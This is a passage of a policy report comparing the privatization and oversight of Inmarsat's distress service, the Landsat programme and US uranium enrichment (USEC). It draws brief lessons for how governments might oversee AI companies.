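The company has changed owners several times. Its public shareholders sold it to Connect Bidco in a deal that American regulators reviewed in 2019, as Connect Bidco and Inmarsat's *Letter of Agreement* (2019) records. It now belongs to Viasat, an American satellite operator. On September 9, 2025, IMSO and Inmarsat ended the 1999 agreement and signed a new one. The new agreement, IMSO's *Public Services Agreement* (2025), closely follows the *Reference Public Services Agreement*, IMSO's standard contract for any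 recognized provider.

| Subject | 1999 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Public duties | Distress and safety service, plus four wider duties (deleted from 2008) | Distress and safety service only |
| Withdrawing a service | Inmarsat must consult IMO and keep every distress function available | Three years' notice for a change or partial withdrawal, five for a complete one; IMSO must confirm and IMO endorse |
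| Interruptions | Notice of failures beyond the company's control | 24 hours' notice of planned interruptions, and a report within 24 hours of others; recovery exercises with IMSO present |
| Breach | Meetings, a shareholders' meeting, arbitration, court orders | Warning letter, letter of non-compliance, possible loss of IMO's recognition; arbitration |
| Funding | £300,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, plus a legal fund | A share of a budget that IMSO's Assembly approves |
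| Closing the company | No specific clause | Only in insolvency, after consulting IMSO |
| IMSO's right to end the agreement | At any time | On five years' notice, or at once in some cases of default or insolvency |

IMSO's strongest threat against Inmarsat is the loss of recognition for its service, which now depends on IMO. If Inmarsat does not correct a failure in time, IMSO recommends whether to keep, suspend or withdraw recognition, and IMO makes the final decision. The threat is more credible now that ships have an alternative. When Inmarsat was the only provider, withdrawing recognition would have hurt ships at least as much as the company. Outsiders can hardly tell whether IMSO has ever started the process, because the letters involved are confidential.

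The new funding rules also put IMSO in a better position than ITSO. Member states approve the budget and split its cost among the providers by a formula, so no company negotiates the basic amount with its own supervisor. Exceptional costs are still open to negotiation. The company must pay for arbitration, including any of IMSO's legal fees that the arbitrator considers reasonable.

IMSO did give up some rights. It can no longer ask for a shareholders' meeting, and it no longer has a clause expressly entitling it to court orders. Inmarsat may also transfer its obligations in a merger or acquisition without IMSO's consent. IMSO still owns the Inmarsat name, and changes to certain articles of the company's constitution still need its approval.

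Neither contract could guarantee the service through a bankruptcy. Under the 2025 terms, an insolvent Inmarsat must talk to IMSO about finding a successor to take over the distress service and Inmarsat's share of IMSO's budget. If IMSO gets no reasonable assurance, its remedy is to end the agreement, but that would not keep the satellites working. Ships would then depend on the remaining providers for distress service, and IMSO would depend on them for its income.

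### Why the oversight lasted, and what it leaves out

The distress duty that IMSO oversees is narrow and fairly easy to check, because a ship either can or cannot send an alert and the company has to report interruptions. IMO also needs to know whether the service works, since its rules require ships to carry equipment that depends on it. No comparable regulator backed Intelsat's duty to serve countries that depended on it.

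The difference also appears within the 1999 agreement, which put the same company under the same overseer for all five duties. The distress duty grew into a system covering several companies, while the promise to remote areas disappeared. Comparing these two duties is more informative than comparing Inmarsat with Intelsat, which differed in many other ways. But the distress duty was both easier to measure and more useful to a regulator, so we cannot tell which of these advantages mattered.

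Aviation offers a partial test, because planes also used Inmarsat for safety communications and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had technical standards for them. ICAO's secretariat welcomed Denmark's proposal in 2003, but the working group knew of no formal discussion of the matter among ICAO's governments. Lyall (2004), a lawyer at the University of Aberdeen who had doubts about both privatizations, asked whether IMSO's mandate should extend beyond the changes that shipping required. IMSO's present mandate covers maritime distress communications and ship tracking but does not list aviation safety. Technical standards and a sympathetic regulator were apparently not enough to add it. IMO had gone further than ICAO by insisting on the oversight and building its own rules around the service.

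IMSO has no say over who may build or launch satellites. It supervises companies that apply to provide distress services, and a company can sell other communications at sea without applying. Inmarsat's *Supplemental disclosure document* (2016) listed Iridium as a competitor already selling maritime communications, although Iridium's distress service was not planned to start until 2018. A similar residual body could check that an AI company kept a required safety service running, but it would have no authority over a developer that never applied for recognition. A handoff meant to end the acute risk period would have to bind that developer too.

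## Landsat: sold to a company and taken back

Intelsat and Inmarsat stayed private after their members gave up control. But the US government took back Landsat, its earth-observation programme, after seven years, while the company's contract was still running.

### What Landsat records and who wanted it

NASA, the US space agency, launched the first Landsat satellite on July 23, 1972. The satellites measure light and heat from the land in several bands, from blue to infrared. From 1982 their main instrument, the Thematic Mapper, could pick out objects 30 metres across, which is enough detail to tell soil from vegetation, or one kind of forest from another. Each new satellite takes images comparable with the old ones, so users can see how a place has changed over decades.

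Landsat's early users were mainly federal agencies and a small group of researchers. Companies then formed to interpret the images for government and for oil, gas and mining firms. Later users included farmers, city planners and McDonald's, which studied suburban growth to decide where to put restaurants. These examples come from *Remotely Sensed Data From Space* (1992), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions.

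In 1979 the Carter administration recommended moving Landsat from NASA to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which ran the weather satellites, and planning for an eventual transfer to private operators. It thought the technology was mature and the number of users would grow. The Reagan administration wanted to move faster because it wanted to stop paying for Landsat. In 1983 it proposed selling both Landsat and the weather satellites. Congress refused to sell the weather satellites but was willing to sell Landsat.

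Some of Landsat's own supporters agreed because they feared the administration would otherwise cancel the programme, according to Normand (2021) in *Landsat 9 and the Future of the Sustainable Land Imaging Program*. According to OTA, most analysts were extremely pessimistic about whether the market would pay for satellites, and the customer base had shrunk each time the price went up.

### The 1984 Act and the contract with EOSAT

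President Reagan signed the Land Remote Sensing Commercialization Act on July 17, 1984. Seven companies answered the government's request for proposals, and two reached final negotiations. The government changed the ground rules during the talks, and one of the two, a Kodak venture, dropped out, leaving the Earth Observation Satellite Company (EOSAT), a joint venture of RCA and Hughes Aircraft.

EOSAT took over operating Landsats 4 and 5 under contract to the Department of Commerce, but the government kept the satellites. The company acquired the exclusive right to sell Landsat images and set their price. This right covered all images from Landsat 1 onwards and would extend to Landsat 6.

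In return, EOSAT was to develop two new satellites, Landsats 6 and 7, with its own capital and a $250 million federal subsidy. The government promised to pay for both launches and to cover the cost of operating Landsats 4 and 5 for their expected lifetimes. The plan was for sales to pay for later satellites once the subsidy ran out.

The Act also required EOSAT to offer its unenhanced data, meaning images corrected only for distortions, to every buyer on the same terms. This was meant to reassure some countries, which feared that others would use satellite images of their territory to gain an economic advantage.

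### Prices and sales

| Date | Seller | Price of one image |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1982 | Government | $20 to $200 |
| 1982 | Government | $2,000 (Thematic Mapper) |
| 1985 | NOAA, before the transfer | $4,400 |
| 1985 | EOSAT, after the transfer | $3,300 |
| 1992 | EOSAT | $4,400 |
| 1999–2008 | Government | About $600 |
| Since the 2008 policy | Government | Free |

The figures for 1982 to 1992 come from OTA and the rest from Normand. The price jumped in 1982 partly because the new images were much more detailed. Most of the increase happened before EOSAT sold anything. The White House budget office ordered in 1981 that sales cover operating costs, and NOAA then raised prices further to prepare customers for a commercial seller. EOSAT began by cutting the price by a quarter. When it later returned the price to $4,400, that was still less than NOAA's 1985 price after adjusting for inflation.

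So the images became expensive because the government had decided, while it still ran Landsat, that users should pay for the system. Private management did not by itself raise the price.

The higher prices drove away scientists in particular. Normand writes that orders fell even though computers and mapping software were improving, and that some researchers switched to free or cheaper images from weather satellites, which show far less detail. EOSAT offered researchers about $1 million in grants to buy data, enough for roughly 230 images at full price. A study of change across a continent could need many more. Landsat images cost money from 1972 to 2008, and sales in that period never exceeded 3,000 a month.

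The equal-terms rule made this harder to fix. A satellite costs nearly the same to run however many customers it has, and businesses with such costs often charge more to customers who can afford it. An oil company might have paid $4,400 for an image that a university could not afford. OTA concluded that the Act had in effect imposed a single price on both. Its advisers disagreed about whether two prices would have worked. One federal manager predicted "an administrative nightmare", partly because many university researchers also consult for companies.

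### The subsidy dispute

The Reagan administration decided not to pay everything it had promised. It argued with Congress about the money for several years, and with EOSAT about whether to launch the new satellites on the space shuttle or an ordinary rocket. A revised contract eventually called for Landsat 6 only, although both sides had earlier agreed that unbroken coverage needed two satellites. In 1989 the programme nearly shut down because the government had promised operating money only for the expected lifetimes of Landsats 4 and 5, and their replacement was not ready.

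EOSAT also had a foreign rival from 1986, when France launched the first SPOT satellite. SPOT's images were sharper, while Landsat's covered more of the spectrum, so the two competed for some customers while others bought both. OTA thought that SPOT's arrival had enlarged the market. EOSAT probably lost some sales to SPOT, but the price and the broken funding promises explain more of its failure.

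### OTA's diagnosis

OTA called the experiment "only partially successful". EOSAT had made data handling cheaper and was covering the cost of its own work, but it could not earn enough to buy satellites. Landsat 6 alone would cost the government about $220 million. To recover that at $4,400 an image, EOSAT would have had to sell 50,000 images, or 10,000 a year over the satellite's five-year life, before paying any of its own running costs. OTA did not expect sales on that scale.

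The study also warned that the result did not show whether a private company could do well with a satellite of its own design, because EOSAT had to operate a system designed for government needs and charge every customer the same price. Stop-start federal support had hurt the market too, because customers will not build a business on images that may stop coming.

OTA's evidence on prices came largely from a one-day workshop in May 1992. Many participants stood to gain from cheaper images, so they were bound to agree that lower prices would increase use, though later events proved them right. The comparison of costs with revenue does not depend on their opinions.

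The study also helps explain why Intelsat could survive as a company when Landsat could not. Communications satellites entered a large existing telephone market and were cheaper than the undersea copper cables of the time. Landsat had to create its market, and most of the money in it went to other firms, which turned raw images into maps and forecasts. OTA cited an estimate that their industry might reach $2 billion a year by 1993. EOSAT could legally have entered that business but chose not to.

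### Why the government took it back

During the Gulf War of 1991, the US military used Landsat and SPOT images to map the region. A Defense Intelligence Agency official told Congress that the military would use "everything we can get our hands on". Scientists studying climate change had also come to value the long series of comparable images. The Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *Landsat* lists these military and scientific uses as two of four reasons for the reversal. The other two were competition from foreign satellites, especially SPOT, and growing evidence that a company might never supply images on the scale federal agencies needed.

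Military and scientific users both wanted Landsat to keep supplying images, but neither group brought in much revenue. Their demand strengthened the case for continuing the program, but not for running it commercially.

Congress, the White House and the agencies reviewed their options in 1991, and the *Land Remote Sensing Policy Act* became law on October 28, 1992. In it, Congress repealed the 1984 Act and found that full commercialization "cannot be achieved within the foreseeable future" and that the cost of the images had impeded scientific research. NASA and the Department of Defense were to manage the programme together, split the cost about equally and build Landsat 7 as quickly as practicable. They were to charge Landsat 7 users only the extra cost of filling each order.

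In the 1992 Act, Congress kept commercialization as a long-term goal and let the government license companies to fly their own satellites. Those companies could choose their customers and charge them different prices, which EOSAT had never been allowed to do.

### What the government could not get back quickly

Taking Landsat back was legally fairly easy because the government still owned the satellites, kept an archive of images in South Dakota and could call on NASA's engineers. Intelsat's former owners had nothing comparable after 2001. Even so, the government took most of the 1990s to recover what it had lost.

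The slowest part of taking Landsat back was replacing the hardware. Landsat 6 failed to reach orbit in October 1993. Years of argument over funding had left no second satellite ready to replace it, and NASA did not launch Landsat 7 until 1999. Until then, the record depended mainly on Landsat 5, which had been in orbit since 1984 and happened to keep working until 2011. If it had failed in 1995, no later spending could have filled the gap, because nobody can photograph the land as it was in the past. The wait proved tolerable for land images, but a state that gave up frontier AI and changed its mind during the acute risk period might not have six years to rebuild its capacity.

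EOSAT also still held the rights to sell images from Landsats 1 to 6. OTA warned that ending the contract could cost the government millions of dollars and disrupt the distribution of Landsat 6 data. Congress therefore told the agencies to start negotiating with EOSAT within 30 days. They were to seek gradual price cuts, so that by the time Landsat 7 began operating, federal agencies and the researchers working with them would pay only the cost of filling an order. If the talks did not succeed by September 30, 1993, the agencies had to report on other options, including ending the contract. According to Normand, an image generally cost between $3,000 and $4,000 until 1998, six years after Congress had declared that such prices were harming research.

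Congress wanted EOSAT to promise, among other things, to collect enough images for climate researchers and the military. A company that depends on sales has little reason to record places nobody has ordered, but a scientist may want images of them twenty years later. The government's archive was incomplete: in 2006 the US Geological Survey (USGS), which keeps it, estimated that it held 1.9 million images, while ground stations in other countries held about 4 million. EOSAT was not responsible for all of this gap, because foreign stations had been receiving and storing images since the first Landsats. The USGS began collecting the missing images in 2010 and had added more than 5 million by the end of 2019.

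Landsat also lacked stable management. The 1992 Act gave it to NASA and the Department of Defense, but several combinations of agencies managed it before NASA and the USGS took joint charge in 1998.

### Free images

In 2008 the USGS announced that it would make its whole Landsat archive free online. Users downloaded nearly a million images in 2009, the first full year. Even at the pace of the best month under any paid system, the yearly total would have been 36,000, so use rose at least 25-fold.

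Faster internet connections and cheaper computing helped, but they cannot explain such a sudden jump. The earlier price cut, from over $3,000 to about $600 an image in 1999, did not raise sales above 3,000 a month. Demand jumped only when the images became free, probably because research on change over time needs hundreds or thousands of them, which is prohibitively expensive even at $600 each. Download counts do overstate use compared with sales, since people take free images that they would never have paid for and may not look at.

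Landsat downloads passed 100 million in March 2020, not counting copies used through services such as Google Earth. Researchers at the USGS estimated the benefit to users at $3.45 billion in 2017, including about $2.06 billion in the United States. The USGS has an interest in a high figure, but even a small fraction of that annual benefit would compare well with the $857 million NASA spent on Landsat 8, which was launched in 2013 and built to last for years.

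In 2019 an advisory group recommended against bringing back fees for the standard images. It expected the fees to raise little money, much of which would have come from federal agencies.

### The plan to buy images from companies

Landsat 9 followed in 2021. NASA then planned a much more capable successor, Landsat Next, with three sets of instruments. President Trump's May 2025 budget request proposed restructuring that mission while NASA looked for cheaper ways to keep collecting images (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

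NASA asked a team to compare the alternatives, including buying everything from companies. The *Landsat Next Mission Alternatives Assessment Team (MAAT) Co-Chair's Report* (2025) praises the progress of commercial satellites but finds that no combination of providers meets all of Landsat's requirements. The providers lack the means to calibrate their own instruments. Different satellites would also probably record different bands at different times, and nobody yet knows how well such images can be combined. The team considered selling one set of instruments to a company but doubted that this was feasible.

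The government has since chosen both to build another satellite and to move toward a commercial solution. NASA has reduced the mission to a single satellite, Landsat 10, which it expects to launch in 2031, and says the data will be free (NASA 2026). The White House's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027* calls for "one final Government satellite" and requests $109 million for a phased move to a commercial solution. Congress may not agree. For 2026, the White House asked for $18.8 billion for all of NASA and Congress provided $24.4 billion, according to Payload's *White House Requests $18.8B FY27 Budget for NASA*.

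NASA and USGS's *Sustainable Land Imaging (SLI) Commercial Transition* (2026), a presentation to companies on August 31, sets a target date of 2035 at the latest for commercial data to supply all or most of the Landsat products that the USGS distributes. Trials in 2027 and 2028 would begin with a few products, such as maps of burned land and surface water. Some would enter regular service from 2029, and after a review in 2031 commercial data would start to replace the government's own. Work has begun on a small scale. EarthDaily (2026), a satellite company, announced on October 26 that NASA had given it a $3 million order to test its images against Landsat's standards.

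The plan addresses several of OTA's criticisms of the 1984 arrangement. The government would buy images from several competing companies, which would design their own satellites and could sell to other customers. It would give the basic images away, so scientists would not have to pay for the system. OTA had described a version of this in 1992, when NASA agreed to buy $43.5 million of ocean data from a private satellite and the company used that commitment to raise money to build it.

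The new plan still depends on steady federal payments, and the old one failed for lack of them. NASA and the USGS have not decided how long the contracts should run, what the images should cost, or how to license them so that they stay free to users. Landsat 10 has a design life of at least five years, which would take it to about 2036. It may well last longer, as Landsat 5 did. If it does not, and the companies fall short in 2035, the government would have about a year to replace the satellite, a job that took from 1992 to 1999 last time.

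## US uranium enrichment: the sale of USEC and the state's return

When the US government sold its uranium enrichment business in 1998, it kept the plants, much as it had kept the Landsat satellites. Keeping them did not help it rebuild the business later, because they were obsolete. The last plant stopped enriching uranium in 2013, and the government is now paying companies to build replacements.

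Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits easily enough to power a reactor or a bomb. Natural uranium is 0.7 percent uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors is 3 to 5 percent, and weapons material is more than 90 percent. The same technology can produce both fuel and weapons material, so the US government at first owned everything involved.

### From monopoly to government corporation

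The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of the country's fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and the plants that produced it. A second Act, in 1954, let companies build and own reactors under licence, though the government still owned the fuel. Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel in 1964, and utilities could then buy natural uranium from mining companies and pay the government to enrich it. The government gave up the less dangerous activities first and kept enrichment until 1998.

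Two presidents tried to move enrichment toward private ownership. In 1969 Richard Nixon asked the Commission to run its enrichment plants more like a business, with the aim of eventually selling them, according to Government Executive's *Meltdown*. In 1975 Gerald Ford proposed that private companies build the next plants with government guarantees. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Notes on Meeting with the President* (1975) show that he expected Congress's atomic energy committee to meet within about two weeks, but Congress never passed the plan.

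The US government supplied the whole world market for enriched uranium until the 1970s. It then stopped taking on foreign customers because it doubted it could keep up with demand, according to Wald, in *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)*. European countries built their own plants, many of them with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards. The American plants used the older process of gaseous diffusion, which pumps the gas through a long series of filters. Centrifuges need about 90 percent less electricity.

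The programme was in trouble well before the government sold it. GAO's *The U.S. Uranium Enrichment Services Program* (1985) found that its competitive position had steadily deteriorated. GAO's *The Future of DOE's Uranium Enrichment Program* (1988) also identified ageing plants, billions of dollars in unrecovered costs and multibillion-dollar payments for electricity the programme had not used. In 1990 the investment bank Smith Barney advised the government that the contractors running the plants had no incentive to improve them, because the government reimbursed their costs and paid them a fee on top. GAO's *Comments on Proposed Legislation to Restructure DOE's Uranium Enrichment Program* (1991) agreed that a corporation could work more efficiently.

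The Energy Policy Act of 1992 created the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), with the government as its only owner. USEC took over uranium enrichment in July 1993 and leased two diffusion plants from the Department of Energy (DOE), at Paducah in Kentucky and near Portsmouth in Ohio. It paid the Treasury $325 million in dividends between 1993 and 1996.

### What the government sold and what it kept

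Congress authorized the sale in the USEC Privatization Act of 1996. It wanted the sale to create a lasting company, keep the plants running, support a reliable domestic uranium industry and, as far as these goals allowed, bring the highest possible price. USEC's finance chief told Government Executive (1997) that the government would "receive a large check". On July 28, 1998, the government sold its shares to the public at $14.25 each.

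Accounts of the proceeds differ in what they count. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) records nearly $1.4 billion from the shares and $500 million that USEC borrowed and handed to the government, or about $1.9 billion in total. The figure of about $3 billion in other accounts also includes about $1.2 billion in cash that the government kept from USEC's accounts at the Treasury. That cash belonged to a government corporation before the sale, so $1.9 billion is the better measure of what the sale raised.

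Some of that money paid for assets that DOE had recently given to USEC. Between 1993 and 1998 DOE transferred about 73 million pounds of natural uranium to USEC, nearly 43 million of it in April and May 1998. The whole stock was worth roughly $700 million at the market price then, about $25 a kilogram. USEC also received a laser enrichment process that had cost DOE more than $1.7 billion to develop, contracts with 64 utilities, a lease at a nominal rent, and electricity for less than two cents a kilowatt-hour.

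The government kept nearly all the liabilities. GAO's *Uranium Enrichment* (1995) put the government's continuing obligations from the enrichment programme, including site clean-up, at $17.8 billion or more. The government would have owed this money even if it had kept USEC, but investors would probably not have paid $1.4 billion for a company that also had to meet those obligations. GAO's *Comments on Smith Barney's Uranium Enrichment Analysis* (1990) had recommended that the new corporation bear the costs of clean-up and modernization.

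It is less clear whether the price was fair. By law, the sale had to raise at least as much as USEC would be worth to the government if it kept the corporation. GAO estimated in 1995 that USEC was worth $2.8 billion to $3.5 billion in government hands, but that a sale would return only $1.7 billion to $2.2 billion. Most of the gap came from the interest rate used to discount future profits. The government borrows at a lower rate than a company, so the same profits are worth more to it today. The sale eventually raised about $800 million more than expected, which GAO credited to the Treasury taking charge of the price. The timing also favored the government, since USEC's shares had lost more than 60 percent of their value by October 2000.

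### A buyer with a competing product

Besides enriching uranium, USEC was the sole American agent for buying uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads. Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had proposed such a purchase in October 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and its nuclear material was poorly guarded. In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy, over 20 years, 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from the warheads, enough for more than 20,000 weapons. Russia would dilute the uranium to reactor grade and expected to receive about $12 billion. USEC would buy the diluted uranium and resell it to utilities, so that the purchase would cost taxpayers nothing.

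The industry prices enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which measure the effort that enrichment takes. SWU accounted for about two-thirds of the value of the Russian fuel, and the natural uranium it contained accounted for the rest. USEC bought the SWU from Russia while producing SWU at its two plants.

Falkenrath (1996), in *The HEU Deal and the U.S. Enrichment Corporation*, calculated that buying from Russia reduced USEC's profits. USEC could make a SWU for about $60, partly because of government subsidies, but had to pay Russia about $82. World demand was flat, so each Russian SWU that USEC sold replaced one of its own and reduced its profit by about $22. At 5.5 million SWU a year, the level planned for the later years of the deal, the reduction would be about $120 million a year. Russian deliveries also left USEC's plants partly idle, which raised the cost of each SWU they made.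 The payments went to Russia's atomic energy ministry, which competed with USEC for customers elsewhere.

USEC could still profit from Russian fuel because it had inherited contracts from DOE at prices well above the market. If a customer paid $112 per SWU, USEC would have earned $30 on a Russian SWU bought for $82, and $52 on one of its own. According to Neff, in *Decision Time for the HEU Deal*, USEC did make about $30 on each Russian SWU until 2000. It could therefore complain that the agreement was costing it money, while its critics pointed out that it was making a profit.

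The margin changed as old contracts ran out and market prices moved:

| Period | Price to Russia per SWU | Comparison | Effect on USEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | $82 | $60 to make its own | $22 less profit than on its own output |
| 1999 | $88.90 | New sales contracts below that price | No profit on new contracts |
| Early 2001 | $90.42 | About $105 market price | About $15 profit |
| USEC's proposed terms, at 2001 prices | About $73 | About $105 market price | About $32 profit |

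The first row uses Falkenrath's figures and the others use Neff's. The 1999 price is the contract price, but USEC paid less that year because of repayments of earlier American credits to Russia.

Before its shares went on sale, USEC had to tell investors that Russian SWU cost it substantially more than its own marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. In the Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security*, published a few months after the sale, Neff estimated that USEC's profits would roughly triple if the Russian deal collapsed. He was not neutral, since the purchase was his idea, but the conflict he described was visible in the company's own filing.

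### The warnings and the replies

The Harper's article *Obama Nominee's Past Includes Botched Privatization of Uranium Company* (2009) lists other critics who predicted that a profit-seeking USEC would conflict with the public interest, including the economist Joseph Stiglitz, unions and mining executives. In *National Security for Sale*, Stiglitz, who had chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, described half in jest how advocates of privatization had looked for something new to sell and asked, "Why not privatize the making of atomic bombs?"

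The first serious damage came from USEC's uranium stockpile. The 1996 Act had given Russia the right to sell the natural uranium in its deliveries, and in June 1998 three Western companies provisionally agreed to buy most of it. Then potential bidders for USEC learned how much uranium DOE had transferred to USEC, and that USEC planned to sell it to raise cash. The three companies expected prices to fall and withdrew within a month. Timbie (2004), in *Energy from Bombs*, gives the same account of the deal's collapse as Neff. This matters because Timbie advised the State Department, which had not opposed the privatization.

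Neff had warned national security officials about the stockpile on May 20. Senator Pete Domenici, who had worked for a decade to privatize USEC, wrote to the White House on June 26 that it needed to consider the new circumstances before the sale. The Treasury filed the prospectus three days later. In September, Russian President Boris Yeltsin told Clinton he was about to end the deal, but Clinton talked him out of it. Congress then provided $325 million, about a sixth of what the government had just raised by selling USEC, to buy the natural uranium from Russia's 1997 and 1998 deliveries.

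The government had taken some precautions. In November 1996, while it still owned USEC, it made the corporation sign a contract with Russia that fixed prices and quantities for five years. A memorandum of April 1997 set out how the government could replace USEC as its agent, and required USEC to keep buying for a year or two if it resigned. Timbie presents these steps as an answer to the conflict of interest. They covered the obvious dangers, that USEC would refuse to buy or would walk away, but did not stop it from selling its uranium stockpile in competition with Russia's. Economists study this problem in the theory of incomplete contracts, which starts from the fact that the people writing a contract cannot foresee every way an agent's interests may diverge from its principal's.

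In 1999 USEC threatened to resign its role under the memorandum unless the government gave it $200 million, because market prices had fallen below what it was paying Russia. GAO found that USEC was earning less on the Russian fuel than it had expected when it went private, but was not losing money. The Secretary of Energy wrote that USEC's true need "may be much lower, or zero", and officials began interviewing possible replacements. In December USEC announced that it would stay, saying it would lose more in the long run by resigning.

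USEC's spokesman, Charles Yulish, told Government Executive that the government had chosen not to spend $8 billion of taxpayers' money on the purchase and that somebody still had to pay Russia. A former Treasury official argued that the privatization should be judged by whether USEC carried out the agreement, not by its share price. By that standard USEC was doing reasonably well, since it paid Russia on time and accepted deliveries promptly. Russia caused most of the delays up to 2000, usually because it could not sell its natural uranium.

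### An oversight committee without records

In May 1998 Clinton created the Enrichment Oversight Committee, with members from about a dozen agencies, to supervise the agreement. In 2000 GAO asked for records of the committee's meetings and learned there were none. The committee met informally when a problem came up. It was supposed to have procedures for replacing USEC, but it had none when USEC threatened to resign and still had none a year later. A National Security Council official told GAO that a plan was unnecessary because USEC was unlikely to resign.

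The committee also had to report on how the Russian purchase was affecting American uranium companies. Its reports for 1998 and 1999 found no material harm, though GAO could not tell what evidence supported them. In August 2000 the committee concluded that the industry had suffered. By then prices had been falling for several years, and employment had dropped by 24 percent since 1995.

DOE replied that GAO had focused too narrowly on procedures and overlooked a sustained record of success. It pointed out that if USEC had resigned, the committee would have had more than a year to find a replacement. This defence is fair, since the government did find several willing companies in 1999 and USEC did back down. But it does not answer GAO's more serious finding that DOE depended on USEC for the figures it needed to assess USEC's claims. USEC said that it had supplied everything required or requested.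 A government that relied on an AI company to carry out a security agreement would face the same problem unless it could check the company's figures independently.

State ownership had not guaranteed control either, because the government could overrule USEC as its owner only when it knew what USEC was doing. In July 1996, when USEC still belonged to the government, Russia offered to raise its deliveries for 1997 from 10 tons of weapons uranium to 18. USEC refused to take more than 12. According to Neff, USEC then asked officials to approve the lower figure without telling them about the offer. USEC had a legal duty to behave like a business, and it was preparing for its own sale.

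### The purchase succeeds and USEC fails

The last Russian shipment arrived in December 2013, by which time Russia had converted all 500 tons. For years, fuel from former Soviet weapons supplied about 10 percent of American electricity. Neff's worst fear did not come true, but the purchase survived only with repeated help from both governments, including the $325 million and new agreements in March 1999.

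USEC's incentives had also changed. By 2000 Russian fuel made up about half of its sales, and its own plants were becoming too expensive to run. It now needed the deal to continue, preferably at a low price. Neff warned in 2001 that USEC might press Russia so hard on price that Russia would pull out. The US government held up the new price formula in 2002 until USEC agreed to build a modern enrichment plant by 2011 and to keep a minimum level of production at Paducah in the meantime. The deal then continued for another eleven years.

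USEC did not build the new plant in time. In June 1998 its chief executive, William Timbers, had argued for a quick sale, saying that delay would hold up the AVLIS laser process. A year later USEC suspended work on AVLIS after spending another $100 million, and Timbers told Congress that the expected return was too low. That left the company with diffusion plants nearly 50 years old and no complete plan for replacing them.

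The sale raised Timbers's salary from $325,000 to $600,000 and brought him a bonus of the same size and stock options worth more than $1 million. USEC's chairman had waived the ethics rule that would have kept him out of the decision. The Nation's *Insider Enrichment* alleged that insider dealing had tainted the whole privatization. The payments to Timbers were far too small to explain the company's later collapse, but they are a reason to doubt its managers' advice on how to sell it.

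As a condition of the sale, USEC had agreed to keep both plants open until 2005, barring certain events such as a fall in its credit rating below investment grade. The rating agencies downgraded it in February 2000. In May 2001 USEC ended production at Portsmouth, and DOE set aside $630 million, partly to keep that plant ready to restart. Paducah, which used about as much electricity as the city of Memphis, ran until May 2013, when USEC stopped enriching uranium. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2014) attributes USEC's final difficulties partly to its rivals' better technology and partly to the Fukushima accident of 2011, after which Japan and Germany took more than 50 reactors offline and the price of enriched uranium fell. USEC filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged as Centrus Energy.

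### Support without a full account

The government never entirely left the enrichment business. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2015) counted 23 transactions between DOE and USEC or its successor from the sale to July 2015. Three helped establish USEC, six served national security, five concerned site management, and three dealt with nuclear materials. Another three corrected earlier transfers, including one of contaminated uranium. The remaining three covered access to restricted data and a pilot project.

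Some of these transactions would have happened under any owner, since somebody had to guard and maintain the sites. Others supported a failing company. DOE contributed about $280 million to USEC's centrifuge programme between 2012 and 2014, nearly half of it through uranium transactions rather than appropriated money. In its largest transfer in those years, DOE gave away depleted uranium, the material left over from enrichment, which another company then paid USEC to enrich again. Estimates of the uranium's value ranged from zero to $300 million, and DOE chose zero. GAO believed DOE probably had no legal authority for this transfer, but DOE disagreed.

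DOE could not always say what its transactions before 2005 had cost, partly because it had changed its accounting system. As a result, nobody can calculate the full public cost of the privatization and compare it with the $1.9 billion.

### The position in 2026

The United States now depends on foreign suppliers for most of its enrichment. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) reports that they provided about 81 percent of the enrichment for American power reactors in 2024, and that Russia alone provided about 20 percent. The only large commercial plant in the country belongs to Urenco, a European company. Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium from August 11, 2024, but let DOE grant waivers until the end of 2027. Centrus, the successor to USEC, which once held the American monopoly, received waivers to import Russian uranium for its customers.

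DOE has awarded one company $900 million to expand production of ordinary reactor fuel, and two others a total of $1.8 billion to produce the more highly enriched fuel that many new reactor designs need. GAO found that DOE had not documented any analysis of whether these awards were enough to achieve the expansion it wanted. The government is paying for the new capacity but does not plan to run the industry itself again.

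Defence needs are harder to meet. International agreements generally bar the United States from using foreign uranium or foreign enrichment technology for military purposes, so it cannot fuel its warships with uranium from Urenco's plant. Since Paducah closed, it has had no plant that can enrich uranium for military use. Even the 16 centrifuges that Centrus operates in Ohio cannot be used for this, because they contain a foreign part.

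The United States is drawing on stockpiled uranium for its military needs. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, expects its uranium for making tritium, a gas that increases the power of warheads, to last until the early 2040s, and its uranium for naval reactors to last until the 2050s. NNSA plans two new enrichment technologies, and in September 2025 it gave BWXT a $1.5 billion contract for a pilot plant. It estimates that its enrichment programmes will cost about $140 billion through 2105. Some of that expense would have arisen without the sale of USEC, because the old plants would have needed replacing under any owner.

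These stocks have made the loss of capacity tolerable so far. The government can take twenty years or more to rebuild because it enriched far more uranium during the Cold War than it now needs.

### Private ownership or old plants?

Wald blames the decision to give private investors a job that was too risky for them, both commercially and politically. He points out that governments own all or part of the major foreign enrichment companies, and that those companies modernized while USEC "botched" the attempt. USEC's conduct fits this account. Within two years of the sale, it had abandoned its main new technology and authorized buying back up to 30 million of its 100 million shares, which would use money that could have gone into a new plant.

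But the government had owned the plants for half a century and had not replaced them either. DOE developed centrifuges from the 1960s to the 1980s and put up a building for them in Ohio, then abandoned the project. While USEC was state-owned, it also paid cash to its shareholder, the Treasury. At the sale it borrowed $500 million for the government's benefit, which cost it about $40 million a year in interest. Its officials complained that the conditions of the sale kept two plants open when the business could support only one, with Russian deliveries making up half its sales.

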